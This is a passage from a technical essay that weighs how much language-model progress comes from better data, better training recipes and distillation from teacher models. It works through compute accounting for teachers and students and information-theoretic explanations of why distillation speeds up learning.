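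Byrnes replied that the data could explain the tenfold difference just as well as unpublished skill. DeepMind had 2.1 terabytes of books, about twenty times as much as the other two projects, and a large archive of news. Gopher was also the oldest of the three, so a general improvement in algorithms over time would have favoured the others. Byrnes accepts that the example doesn't show whether data or unpublished skill was responsible. But it suggests that a tenfold difference can arise without a stronger model as teacher, since nobody claims that Gopher learned from one.

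### Training old and new recipes on old and new data

Researchers can separate the effects of data and algorithms by training models with an old recipe and a new one, each on both old and new data, using the same compute every time. If the old recipe performs as well as the new one when both use the new data, the progress came from the data, and if it still performs worse, the progress came from the recipe.

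In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published model recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and its pages linked from Reddit and ending with OLMo-2 and a heavily filtered collection called UltraFineWeb. They trained every recipe on every dataset and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They also looked for the best balance of model size and amount of training text for each combination, so that a recipe didn't score worse merely because the model was the wrong size.

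At Patel and Han's largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. They also report that the two effects on test scores are mostly additive, so a developer doesn't need a new recipe to benefit from new data.

The compute savings from better data and better training recipes overlap. Multiplying the 12× saving from data by the 3.7× saving from the recipe gives 44×, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. A developer who already had the 2025 data would apparently have gained much less than 3.7× by also adopting the 2025 recipe. Any split into percentages therefore depends somewhat on which change is counted first.

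The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and computer code, did worse than the 2019 collection. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks test knowledge found in ordinary English web text. The Pile might well have come out ahead on programming tests.

There are good reasons to doubt that the same split holds for the largest models. Small models have little capacity to spare, so removing bad text helps them a lot. A very large model can absorb poor text with the good, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to train on it many times. Small experiments also miss much of the value of newer recipes, because many of them keep large training runs stable or fit them into memory, which lets developers use more compute but doesn't reduce the compute a small run needs.

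Yandex has published a much larger comparison, for which it trained four versions of a model on 2 trillion tokens each, adding one set of improvements at a time. If the versions had the same 3 billion active parameters as the finished model, each run used about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, thousands of times more than Patel and Han's largest budget.

| Version | Average score | Gain over the previous version |
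|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 63.0 | |
| With new data | 67.0 | 3.9 |
| With new architecture as well | 68.6 | 1.7 |
| With new training settings as well | 69.1 | 0.5 |

The new data accounts for 64% of the total gain in points, and it improved all 13 scores. On the English version of MMLU-Pro, however, the new architecture added 5.0 points and the data only 3.2. Yandex added the data first and never tried the new architecture on the old data, so the order may have affected the split. The starting architecture was also recent, which left less room to improve it. And many of the tests were Yandex's own tests of factual knowledge in Russian, an area where it had made a particular effort to improve its data.

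The Yandex experiment also included synthetic text, which Patel and Han left out. Their datasets were mostly filtered versions of the same web crawl, so their factor of 12 came from selecting data, not from text written by a teacher model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that a large language model graded several hundred thousand pages to train Yandex's filters, and that the training data included model-written paraphrases, questions and solutions. The improvement of 3.9 points therefore drew partly on compute that other models had used, and Yandex didn't test how much.

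The gains from better data also change with scale in ways that are hard to predict. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of the same web data. Some versions were filtered more strictly, and others contained text rewritten by a language model. The treatment changed the exponents in the scaling law as well as the constants, so a dataset that did best in small runs could do worse than others in larger ones. This weakens any extrapolation of Patel and Han's result to the frontier. It also counts against treating better data as a fixed factor of up to 3×, as Gundlach and colleagues did in their rough total.

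### What differences between companies reveal

Another way to study the question is to compare the models that companies have already released. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on the academic test MMLU-Pro for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They fitted an equation of this form:

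score = effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of company + remainder

Each score was converted to log-odds, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The release-period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the company effect captures whatever makes one developer's models consistently better than another's at the same compute.

Shared progress came to 7.5× between the first and last periods, but the differences between companies were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Within a company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date.

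For the best models, though, compute mattered most, accounting for 77% of the top model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last. The companies' advantages showed up mainly in small models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50.

Mertens and colleagues say that a company's effect covers good datasets and teacher models as well as skill. The equation has no term for whether a model had a teacher, and it includes only the model's own training compute. If one company has better engineers and another trains its models on GPT-4's answers, both look efficient.

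Microsoft, the most efficient company in the study, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate much of the training text for phi-4, so part of the factor of 61 could be compute that OpenAI paid for. Microsoft was also very selective about its data, and the regression can't separate the effect of that selection from the effect of GPT-4o's text. Separating them would require knowing which models had teachers and how much text those teachers produced, which companies often don't publish.

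The differences within companies are just as hard to interpret. A large model trained from scratch and a small one distilled from it might rank far apart even though the same engineers built both. On a hard mathematics test, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles widened from 41× to 186×. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers aimed their training at mathematics, which would fit the argument that much of the measured progress comes from data chosen with the tests in mind.

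### Falling prices

The cost of using AI at a fixed level of ability has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and others, 2025) estimates how much of this fall comes from better software. It covers only open models, which many companies can serve, so that changes in competition wouldn't distort the prices. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it found an improvement of about 3× a year, as quoted by Byrnes.

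This is similar to some estimates for training, but it measures something else. The price of an answer depends mostly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it writes, and much less on the cost of training. If a model with 10 billion parameters can do what once took 100 billion, each token becomes about ten times cheaper to produce, even if the smaller model cost just as much to train.

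Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason for the fall. As the largest models improve, the small models that learn from them improve too, and reach levels that once required a much bigger model. A commenter objected that distillation should give only a single jump, when developers first adopt it. After that, small models would improve at the same rate as their teachers.

Byrnes answered that a constant gap is enough to make prices fall. Suppose one developer distils an older teacher into a model with 100 billion parameters, and a year later another distils a better teacher into a model with 40 billion. With the better teacher, the smaller student could get the same scores as the larger one, and it would cost less than half as much to run. The commenter accepted that this could work when the size of the student is fixed, but wondered whether some of the gain should count as a better algorithm.

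The reply shows that distillation could keep prices falling, but Byrnes has not measured how much of the fall it explains. Small models also improve through better data filtering and through training on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends. Mertens and colleagues suggest that shared progress and company-specific methods both lower prices, but their company effect also includes any gains from teacher models. Tracking the price of a fixed ability using only models whose developers can show that they had no teacher would help show how much distillation contributes. If Byrnes is right, that price would fall much more slowly than the general price, and further falls in the general price would depend on somebody continuing to pay for better teachers.

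## Does distillation still save compute once the teacher is paid for?

Whether distillation saves compute overall depends on how much compute the teacher used and how many students share that teacher. Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used the results to work out how good a student could be for any split of a compute budget between student and teacher.

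They studied logit distillation in pre-training. Every model trained on C4, a public collection of English web text, but students and their teachers used different parts of it. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, not from the actual next word. Training on both made little difference to the loss unless the teacher was very weak.

### Predicting the student's loss

Busbridge and colleagues fitted this law to 697 measurements of distilled students:

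L_S = L_T + G × (A′ / N_S^α′ + B′ / D_S^β′)^γ′

G = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)

L_S is the student's loss on real text and L_T is the teacher's. The student has N_S parameters and trains on D_S tokens. L̃_S is the loss it would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining symbols are fitted constants.

Under the law, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap. The gap shrinks if the student is larger or trains for longer, and grows if the teacher is better. The law's predictions matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

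In the law, the teacher's size and the amount of text it trained on matter only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time should therefore be as useful as a big one trained briefly, if their losses are equal, and it takes less compute to run.

The published constants give the following predictions for a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens:

| Teacher's loss | Student's predicted loss |
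|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.37 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 |
| 1.8 | 2.26 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 |
| 1.3 | 2.45 |

A better teacher helps at first, then helps less, and eventually makes the student worse than it would be with no teacher. This is called the capacity gap. The last three rows are extrapolations, since the same study's formula for ordinary training gives a loss of about 1.9 even for a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 512 billion tokens. But some students in the experiments did get worse as their teachers improved.

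Busbridge and colleagues explain the gap with a simple mathematical model. In the model, a teacher can learn only so many patterns well. As it improves, it devotes some of its capacity to patterns too complex for the student and represents the simpler ones less strongly. The student can copy only the simpler ones, so it ends up with a weaker version of what it could have learned.

They reproduced the effect with very small networks on an artificial puzzle, in which some inputs pointed straight to the answer and others required a search. When they made the teacher bigger, the student improved and then got worse. The same happened when they kept the teacher's size constant and trained it on more examples, so a teacher can be too good for its student without being much larger.

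### Four ways to count the teacher

At 2 FLOP per parameter for a forward pass, the total cost of distillation is

total compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + δ_run × 2 × N_T × D_S + δ_train × 6 × N_T × D_T

N_T is the teacher's number of parameters and D_T is the number of tokens it trained on. The first term covers the student's training. The second covers running the teacher over the student's training text, and the third covers the teacher's own training. The two δs are switches. A value of 1 charges the student for the whole item, 0 charges it nothing, and a value in between charges it a share. (Busbridge and colleagues use a slightly more exact figure for the forward pass, because long contexts add noticeably to the cost of small models.)

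Setting each switch to 0 or 1 gives four scenarios. For each scenario and compute budget, the researchers searched for the best teacher and the best amount of student training, then compared the result with ordinary training on the same budget.

| Scenario | Running the teacher | Training the teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and its outputs are free | 0 | 0 | Distillation wins, up to a budget that grows with the student's size |
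| Teacher exists, but its user must run it | 1 | 0 | Distillation still wins on modest budgets |
| Developer trains a teacher and stores its outputs for reuse | 0 | 1 | Ordinary training wins, or ties at very large budgets |
| Developer trains and runs a teacher for one student | 1 | 1 | Ordinary training wins, or ties at very large budgets |

The best teacher depends on whether the developer's compute budget must cover training the teacher, running it, or both. If the budget covers only running the teacher, the teacher should be small and trained on as much text as possible. If it covers only training, the teacher should follow the usual compute-optimal balance of size and text. If it covers both and is large, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student.

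The teacher's outputs are hard to store. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the full set of probabilities takes up 129 kilobytes per token of text. For 2 trillion tokens, that is about 260 petabytes, which Busbridge and colleagues compare to the data collected in the first ten years of the Large Hadron Collider. Keeping only the 128 largest probabilities reduces this to perhaps 2 petabytes. Training on these reduced outputs alone raised the student's loss by 0.11, but the increase disappeared when they put 30% of the weight on the real next token. With on-policy distillation, a developer can't store the outputs in advance because the student keeps generating new text for the teacher to score.

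### Why ordinary training wins when one student pays for everything

Suppose a developer has 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and needs a model with 1 billion parameters. Ordinary training with the whole budget covers 200 billion tokens and gives a predicted loss of 2.20.

Now suppose the developer spends half the budget on a teacher. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a teacher with about 2.2 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, reaching a loss of 2.21. The other half is enough to distil the student on 57 billion tokens. The student reaches a loss of 2.27, clearly worse than 2.20.

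The teacher in this example is no better than the student could have become by itself. Giving the teacher a bigger share of the budget would improve it but leave even less for the student. An even split may not be the best one, but Busbridge and colleagues found no split that beat ordinary training. They consider this unsurprising, because otherwise training a teacher first would be a better way to minimize the student's loss than minimizing it directly. This argument gives a reason to expect the result but doesn't prove it.

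If someone else supplied the outputs of a teacher with a loss of 2.0, the same developer could distil on all 200 billion tokens and reach a loss of 2.18. Matching this small improvement with ordinary training would take about 1.7 times as much compute.

Busbridge and colleagues report savings of similar size. A student with 500 million parameters needed about three quarters of the usual compute to reach a loss of 2.4, and one with 10 billion parameters needed about half to reach 2.2. They say in an appendix that these figures include the compute used to train the teacher, but that contradicts their main result, so the figures almost certainly exclude it.

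### Why the benefit runs out at large budgets

Even when the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation stops helping once the student has trained for long enough. Distillation doesn't change what a network of a given size can represent, so the lowest loss a 1-billion-parameter model can reach is the same with or without a teacher. Ordinary training approaches that limit as the amount of text grows, while distillation approaches it only if the teacher's loss is exactly right for the student.

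The capacity gap limits how well a student learns from a teacher that is too strong. If the teacher is too weak, the student may outperform it for a while, but with enough text the student learns to copy the teacher completely, and the student's loss rises back to the teacher's level.

Ordinary training needs a larger budget to catch up with distillation when the student is large, because large students take longer to reach their limit. A developer with a large budget and a very small model to train may therefore gain nothing from a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with distillation and switching to ordinary training later, but they did not test this.

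### How many students repay a teacher?

The models in these experiments were small by commercial standards. A hypothetical example with more typical numbers shows how much the savings depend on which compute is counted. Suppose the teacher has 70 billion parameters, the student has 8 billion, and distilling the student on 1 trillion tokens makes it as good as ordinary training on 15 trillion would.

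| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the student on 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Running the teacher over those tokens | 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Ordinary training of the same student | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Distillation gives a 15× compute efficiency gain if we count only the student's training. Including the compute used to run the teacher reduces the gain to 3.8×. If we also include the teacher's training, distillation uses nine times as much compute as ordinary training.

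Each student saves 7.2 × 10²³ − 4.8 × 10²² − 1.4 × 10²³ = 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP before the teacher's training is counted. Dividing the teacher's training compute by this saving gives 11.8, so it takes 12 such students to offset that training. With 100 students, distillation uses about 2.9× less compute overall, including the teacher's training. Adding more students cannot raise this factor above 3.8× unless they reuse stored outputs or learn from a teacher that needs less compute.

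The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 1 trillion distilled tokens can replace 15 trillion ordinary ones. If the student could have done as well on 5 trillion ordinary tokens, it would take about 120 students to save as much compute as training the teacher used. Below 3.9 trillion, no number of students would be enough, because each distilled token takes 3.9 times as much compute as an ordinary one when a 70-billion-parameter model has to process it too.

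Mistral's Ministral 3 models are a real example of models that share a teacher. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company started from an existing 24-billion-parameter model and produced models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, training them on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. In Mistral's own tests of the two 8-billion-parameter base models, Ministral scored 79.3 on a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, against 79.4 for Qwen3, and 62.6 on MATH, against 57.6.

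Trained on 3 trillion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral would have needed about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, including the compute to run its teacher. The Qwen3 model would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about six times as much. The Ministral figure excludes the compute used to train its 24-billion-parameter parent. Mistral also made each smaller model by cutting down a larger one, so the students inherited weights as well as learning from predictions, much as DistilBERT did. The compute saved on three students of this size would probably be less than the compute used to train the parent, though Mistral had already released the parent as a product.

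### What if the teacher would exist anyway?

Companies rarely train a large model only to teach smaller ones. They sell access to it, and by the time they want a student, they have already used the compute to train the teacher. They can't recover that compute, so it shouldn't affect whether they distill. In the hypothetical example, a company that already owns the 70-billion-parameter model can produce its student with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10²³.

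The argument doesn't work for the field as a whole, because distillation barely changes the compute needed to produce both models. Training both in the ordinary way would take 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With distillation, the total is 6.5 × 10²⁴, about 8% less. The company's accounts nevertheless show a 3.8× gain on the student, and a database that records only the student's training shows 15×.

The teacher's training compute is also sunk only once the teacher exists. A teacher can't keep producing better students indefinitely, so each new generation of students needs a new teacher, which someone has to decide to train. If the developer already plans to distil the model when making that decision, the students' benefits are part of the reason for training it, and some of its training compute should be counted toward them.

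### Do the results hold for skills as well as loss?

Busbridge and colleagues measured loss on one kind of English text. Their models' scores on easier tests followed the loss closely, but most of the models did little better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They also extrapolated far beyond their own runs to draw conclusions about large compute budgets, and they didn't test distillation on generated text.

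Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, and used each one to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. They measured each student's improvement over ordinary training on 15 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. The compute columns below apply the formula for total compute to their models, with ordinary training on 50 billion tokens as 1×.

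| Training | Improvement in test scores | Compute, if the teacher already exists | Compute, with the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher, 80 billion tokens | about 4.5% | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| 0.7-billion teacher, 30 billion tokens | 1.3% | 1.1× | 1.4× |
| 1.7-billion teacher, 300 billion tokens | 4.3% | 1.3× | 7.3× |
| 8-billion teacher, 30 billion tokens | 4.3% | 2.6× | 5.4× |
| 8-billion teacher, 300 billion tokens | 2.8% | 2.6× | 31× |

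When the teacher's training is counted, training a model for longer without distillation looks like the better use of compute, as it does in the study of loss. The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, trained on 300 billion tokens, is the same size as its student and scored higher, averaging 43.2% against roughly 42%. If that teacher already exists, distillation saves some compute. The 8-billion-parameter teachers are a poor choice even if they already exist, because running them takes more compute than the extra ordinary training that would give the same improvement. These differences are small and the scores are noisy, so they support the general pattern better than any exact ratio.

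The capacity gap appears here too. As the 8-billion-parameter teacher's training grew from 30 to 300 billion tokens, its student's improvement shrank from 4.3% to 2.8%. But Lu and Liu disagree with the earlier study about what a teacher's loss predicts. They found that it predicted how well the student would fit the text it had trained on, whatever the teacher's size, but didn't reliably predict test scores or performance on other kinds of text. A developer who chooses a teacher by loss alone may therefore choose badly. They also found that mixing the teacher's probabilities with the real next token usually worked better than using the teacher alone, whereas *Ministral 3* reports the opposite.

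Some abilities also pass to students more easily than others. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral base model scored 60.1 on MATH, above its parent's 55.8, but only 59.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where its parent scored 79.3. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. A student that matches a model trained the ordinary way on average may therefore be better at reasoning and worse at recalling facts, so the compute saved depends on which of these a developer cares about.

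Other recent work suggests that developers can save compute by using a smaller teacher. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned about as well from a teacher with 4 billion as from one with 14 billion, though on only two benchmarks. The smaller teacher needs less than a third as much compute per token.

The advice to train for longer also assumes that there is enough text. A developer with only 1 trillion good tokens can't train on 15 trillion fresh ones. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) argues that pre-training is entering a period when developers have to use extra compute to repeat, paraphrase or distill the text they already have. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that with limited data, distilling from a teacher even of the student's own size can beat carefully tuned ordinary training. Even if distillation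 saves no compute once the teacher's training is counted, it could then be worth doing to get more out of scarce text.

### Distillation in post-training

The largest reported savings come from post-training, where a model already trained on trillions of tokens learns a particular skill. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative to distillation at this stage, gives the model one reward per attempt, while in on-policy distillation a teacher scores every token.

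Alibaba's Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on an 8-billion-parameter model, and Thinking Machines quotes the results. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and brought the model to 67.6% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation from a larger model took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4%.

Thinking Machines then tried the method itself on the same family of models. It first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on teacher-written answers to 400,000 questions, which brought it to 60% on AIME. It then compared two ways of getting from there to 70%:

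| Method | Running the teacher (FLOP) | Student (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| More teacher-written answers, up to 2 million questions | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Thinking Machines estimates that on-policy distillation uses 9 to 30 times less compute than training on teacher-written answers. The 9× figure treats those answers as free because other people had already published a large set of them, while the 30× figure includes the compute needed to write them. Counting the teacher's compute increases the saving here only because training on teacher-written answers uses a teacher even more heavily than on-policy distillation does.

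The compute figure for the first method is an extrapolation, since nobody trained the student on all 2 million questions. Both methods also start from the same 400,000 answers. Writing those answers and training on them took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, several times the compute used in the on-policy stage. From the base model to 70%, the total saving is about 4.4×, including the compute used to run the teacher in both cases.

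None of these figures includes the teacher's training. The calculation assumes a teacher with 32 billion parameters, although Thinking Machines used one with 8 billion because it did slightly better. Pre-training the larger one on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning would take about as much compute as the student's share of the first method. On that estimate, each student saves about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so it would take roughly 5,000 students to offset the teacher's pre-training. But it would be unreasonable to attribute all of that compute to mathematical skill alone, since the teacher can do much else.

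In a fairer test, Thinking Machines started the teacher and student from the same 8-billion-parameter base model. It trained the teacher on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in a seventh to a tenth as many training steps and, by the company's estimate, with 50 to 100 times less compute. But when the teacher's training is included, producing the student took 101% to 102% of the compute of the reinforcement learning run. Producing DistilBERT also took more compute than training its teacher alone, because the teacher had to be trained first.

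On those figures, with a second student, distillation would save enough compute to make up for training the teacher. But a second identical student would be useless, since anyone can copy the teacher's weights with almost no compute. Distillation is valuable when the student has to differ from its teacher, for example by being smaller or by combining several teachers' skills. Hugging Face reports that several leading developers now train separate experts in mathematics, coding and other areas with reinforcement learning, then distil them all into one model of the same size. Those developers train every teacher themselves, so distillation slightly increases the total compute they use, but it gives them all the skills in one model.

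## Why can a student learn cheaply what cost the teacher so much?

The phrase "borrowed compute" implies that somebody used compute to work something out and the student gets the result without repeating the work. But a teacher can also pass on things that don't come from computation, such as facts from documents the student never had, so whether the phrase fits depends on what the student receives.

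### Can a teacher add any information?

One simple argument is that a teacher trained on public data has nothing to offer a student with access to the same web pages. All the teacher's information about the world came from those pages, so its answers can't contain more than the pages do.

Information theory makes this exact. The mutual information I(W; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. Let W be the world, X the web pages, and Y anything computed from the pages. The data processing inequality then states that

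I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

A teacher's answers are an example of Y, so a student that already has the pages should gain nothing from them.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) uses this inequality to explain why models often get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output. In one example, a model judged whether answers met requirements that it had to infer from the conversation, then trained on its own judgements. It accepted fewer of the same answers after each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. Li and colleagues argue that synthetic data helps only when something outside this training loop, such as a program that checks answers or a fixed teacher, adds information that the existing data lacks.

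Teachers trained on exactly the same data as their students still speed up training, as an experiment with GPT-2 described below shows. Under a strict reading of the criterion above, they would add nothing. The inequality is correct, but it assumes a learner with unlimited compute, which could extract everything in the web pages by itself.

### Information for a learner with limited compute

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of an intercepted enemy message in code. In Shannon's theory, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded one, because somebody with unlimited compute could break the code. For a reader with limited compute, the coded message is useless until somebody decodes it.

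They define information relative to V, the set of predictors that a learner is able to use:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average value of −log p(Y) that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation on the data can increase I_V. For example, suppose X is two coin flips, Y records whether they differ, and V contains only predictors that add up a score for each coin. These predictors do no better than guessing, so I_V is zero, even though the flips determine Y completely. Adding a third column that records whether the coins differ raises I_V to one bit, because the simple predictors can use that column even though it contains no new fact about the coins.

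Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend the idea by separating structure from noise. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they take the program P that minimizes

length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

The second term is the part of the data that the best program still can't predict. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract.

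An experiment meant to show that computation can create epiplexity used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A rule updated every cell 48 times, based only on the states of the cell and its two neighbours, and language models were trained to predict the last row from the first. The models learned one rule's patterns almost at once and never learned to predict another's. With a third rule, they kept improving throughout training and extracted far more structure. The three programs are almost identical and use the same amount of compute, so using compute to generate data doesn't guarantee that a student can learn anything from it.

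Google DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero is a more familiar case. It learned chess from the rules alone, which fit on a page, and ended up with megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics. Somebody with unlimited compute could derive all of this from the rules, but for everyone else, the trained model contains knowledge that the rules don't provide in usable form. Computation can work out the consequences of what a learner already has, but it can't supply missing facts, such as who won a particular chess tournament in 1987. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

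### Finding six bits among a hundred

A puzzle called sparse parity shows how large the gap can be between having information and being able to use it. Each example is a string of 100 random bits, with a label that is 1 if an odd number of the bits in six fixed positions are ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find out which six positions matter, and there are 1,192,052,400 possible sets.

A few dozen examples are enough to identify the right six positions. A wrong set of six matches a label only half the time, so each new example rules out about half the remaining wrong candidates. After 30 examples about one wrong candidate is left, and after 40 there is almost certainly none. But a learner that tests the candidates one by one may have to go through more than a billion of them. A teacher can remove this search by naming the six positions, which takes only about 30 bits.

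Neural networks struggle with the puzzle for a related reason, although they don't test candidates one by one. No group of five or fewer positions predicts the label better than chance, so training gets almost no signal about which positions matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, call the problem "statistically easy but computationally hard". With n positions of which k matter, their networks needed roughly n^O(k) training steps. Accuracy stayed flat for most of that time and then jumped, although the networks had been making gradual progress that the accuracy didn't show.

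A learner can also solve the puzzle without a teacher or the billion-candidate search, if it knows that it is looking for a parity and that none of the labels are wrong. Each example is then an equation about which positions count. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, needs only about d³ steps for d positions, or about a million here. The compute a teacher saves therefore depends on how the student would otherwise have learned.

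### How a teacher reveals what it found

A fully trained teacher is little help with this puzzle if it provides only its answers, because those are the correct labels, which the student already has. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a half-trained teacher is useful instead.

Their teacher network had 50,000 hidden units and their student had 100. The teacher's accuracy jumped after about 10 million training steps. They saved copies of the teacher at the beginning, middle and end of the jump, and trained each student on one copy for a million steps before switching to the final teacher. Only students that started with the copy from the middle of the jump reached 100% accuracy.

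At that point, the teacher's answers were correlated with each of the six relevant positions individually. The true labels have no such correlation, so it must come entirely from the teacher's mistakes. The student can use these mistakes to identify the six positions, then learn from the final teacher how to combine them.

Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that this reduces the number of examples a student needs. With d positions, k of which matter, learning from labels alone takes at least on the order of d^(k−1) examples. Learning from one good intermediate copy and the final teacher takes about 2^k × d² / ε², where ε is the target loss. For 100 positions, six of which matter, and a target loss of 0.1, that is 10 billion examples against 64 million, ignoring constants. The ratio is more meaningful than the absolute numbers, since the very wide teacher in the experiment needed only about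 10 million examples. The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer and a simplified training procedure with large batches, whereas the experiments trained on one example at a time.

This is the clearest case of a student using somebody else's compute, because it skips most of the search done in training the teacher. Running the half-trained teacher over a million examples takes about 3% of the compute needed to train it that far, by the usual estimate that a forward pass takes a third of the compute of a training step.

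Something similar happens with ordinary text. Panigrahi and colleagues trained small BERT models on Wikipedia and books, and students predicted hidden words more accurately when they learned from a series of the teacher's checkpoints. The most useful early checkpoint relied heavily on neighbouring words, and a small student can probably learn these short-range patterns more easily than long-range ones.

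People who buy answers from a commercial model normally have access only to its finished version, but that version's written reasoning can also reveal what the model learned. A worked solution to the parity puzzle that combines the relevant bits one at a time shows which bits are relevant. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* proves that a transformer can learn parity efficiently from such steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can then learn to give the answer directly, as the training examples gradually leave out more of the steps. In both cases, whoever writes the steps must already know the positions of the six relevant bits.

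### Faster learning from better labels

Distillation can also speed up learning when there is no hidden combination to find. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) studied a teacher that multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. A student given this probability can calculate the exact total, whereas a yes-or-no label would reveal only whether the total was positive or negative. Each example gives the student one equation in the d unknown weights, so d examples are enough to recover the teacher completely. For images of 784 pixels, that means 784 examples.

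The student can still do well with fewer than d examples. If the two classes are clearly separated, the student's expected error falls at least as fast as γⁿ, where n is the number of examples and γ is less than 1.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The teacher and student are both linear, and the student trains on the teacher's exact probabilities until it converges. Phuong and Lampert also measure error as disagreement with the teacher, so a student that perfectly copies a bad teacher has an error of zero.

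*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) connected distillation to learning in which a teacher has extra information during training. For example, the student might have to recognize cancer from a biopsy image, while the teacher can also use an oncologist's written report. With n training examples, a learner's error typically shrinks like 1/√n on hard problems but can shrink like 1/n on easy ones. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.001 takes a million examples at the slow rate and a thousand at the fast one.

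They argue that a good teacher can move the student towards the fast rate, but they partly assume this. They assume that the teacher learns at the fast rate and that the student learns faster from the teacher than from ordinary labels, then show what follows if both are true. The biopsy example also has little to do with compute, because the report contains an expert's observations that the student might never extract from the image.

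A third explanation is that a teacher removes noise. In the earlier tea example, a student without the teacher's soft targets would need about 2,400 similar sentences to estimate the 0.60 probability of "cup" with a standard error of 0.01.

*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proves a version of this for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Students trained with and without a teacher reach the same solution, but the teacher's labels make the student's estimates vary less during training. The benefit grows with the randomness of the original labels and disappears when they have none. The proof assumes that the teacher has found the best possible fit, and it covers only the late stages of training.

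They then tested the idea on language models, using GPT-2 medium as the teacher and GPT-2 small as the student. The distilled student needed fewer steps to reach a given loss, and the saving was largest on the least predictable text. Because both models trained on the same text, the speed-up must have come from the work the teacher had already done on it.

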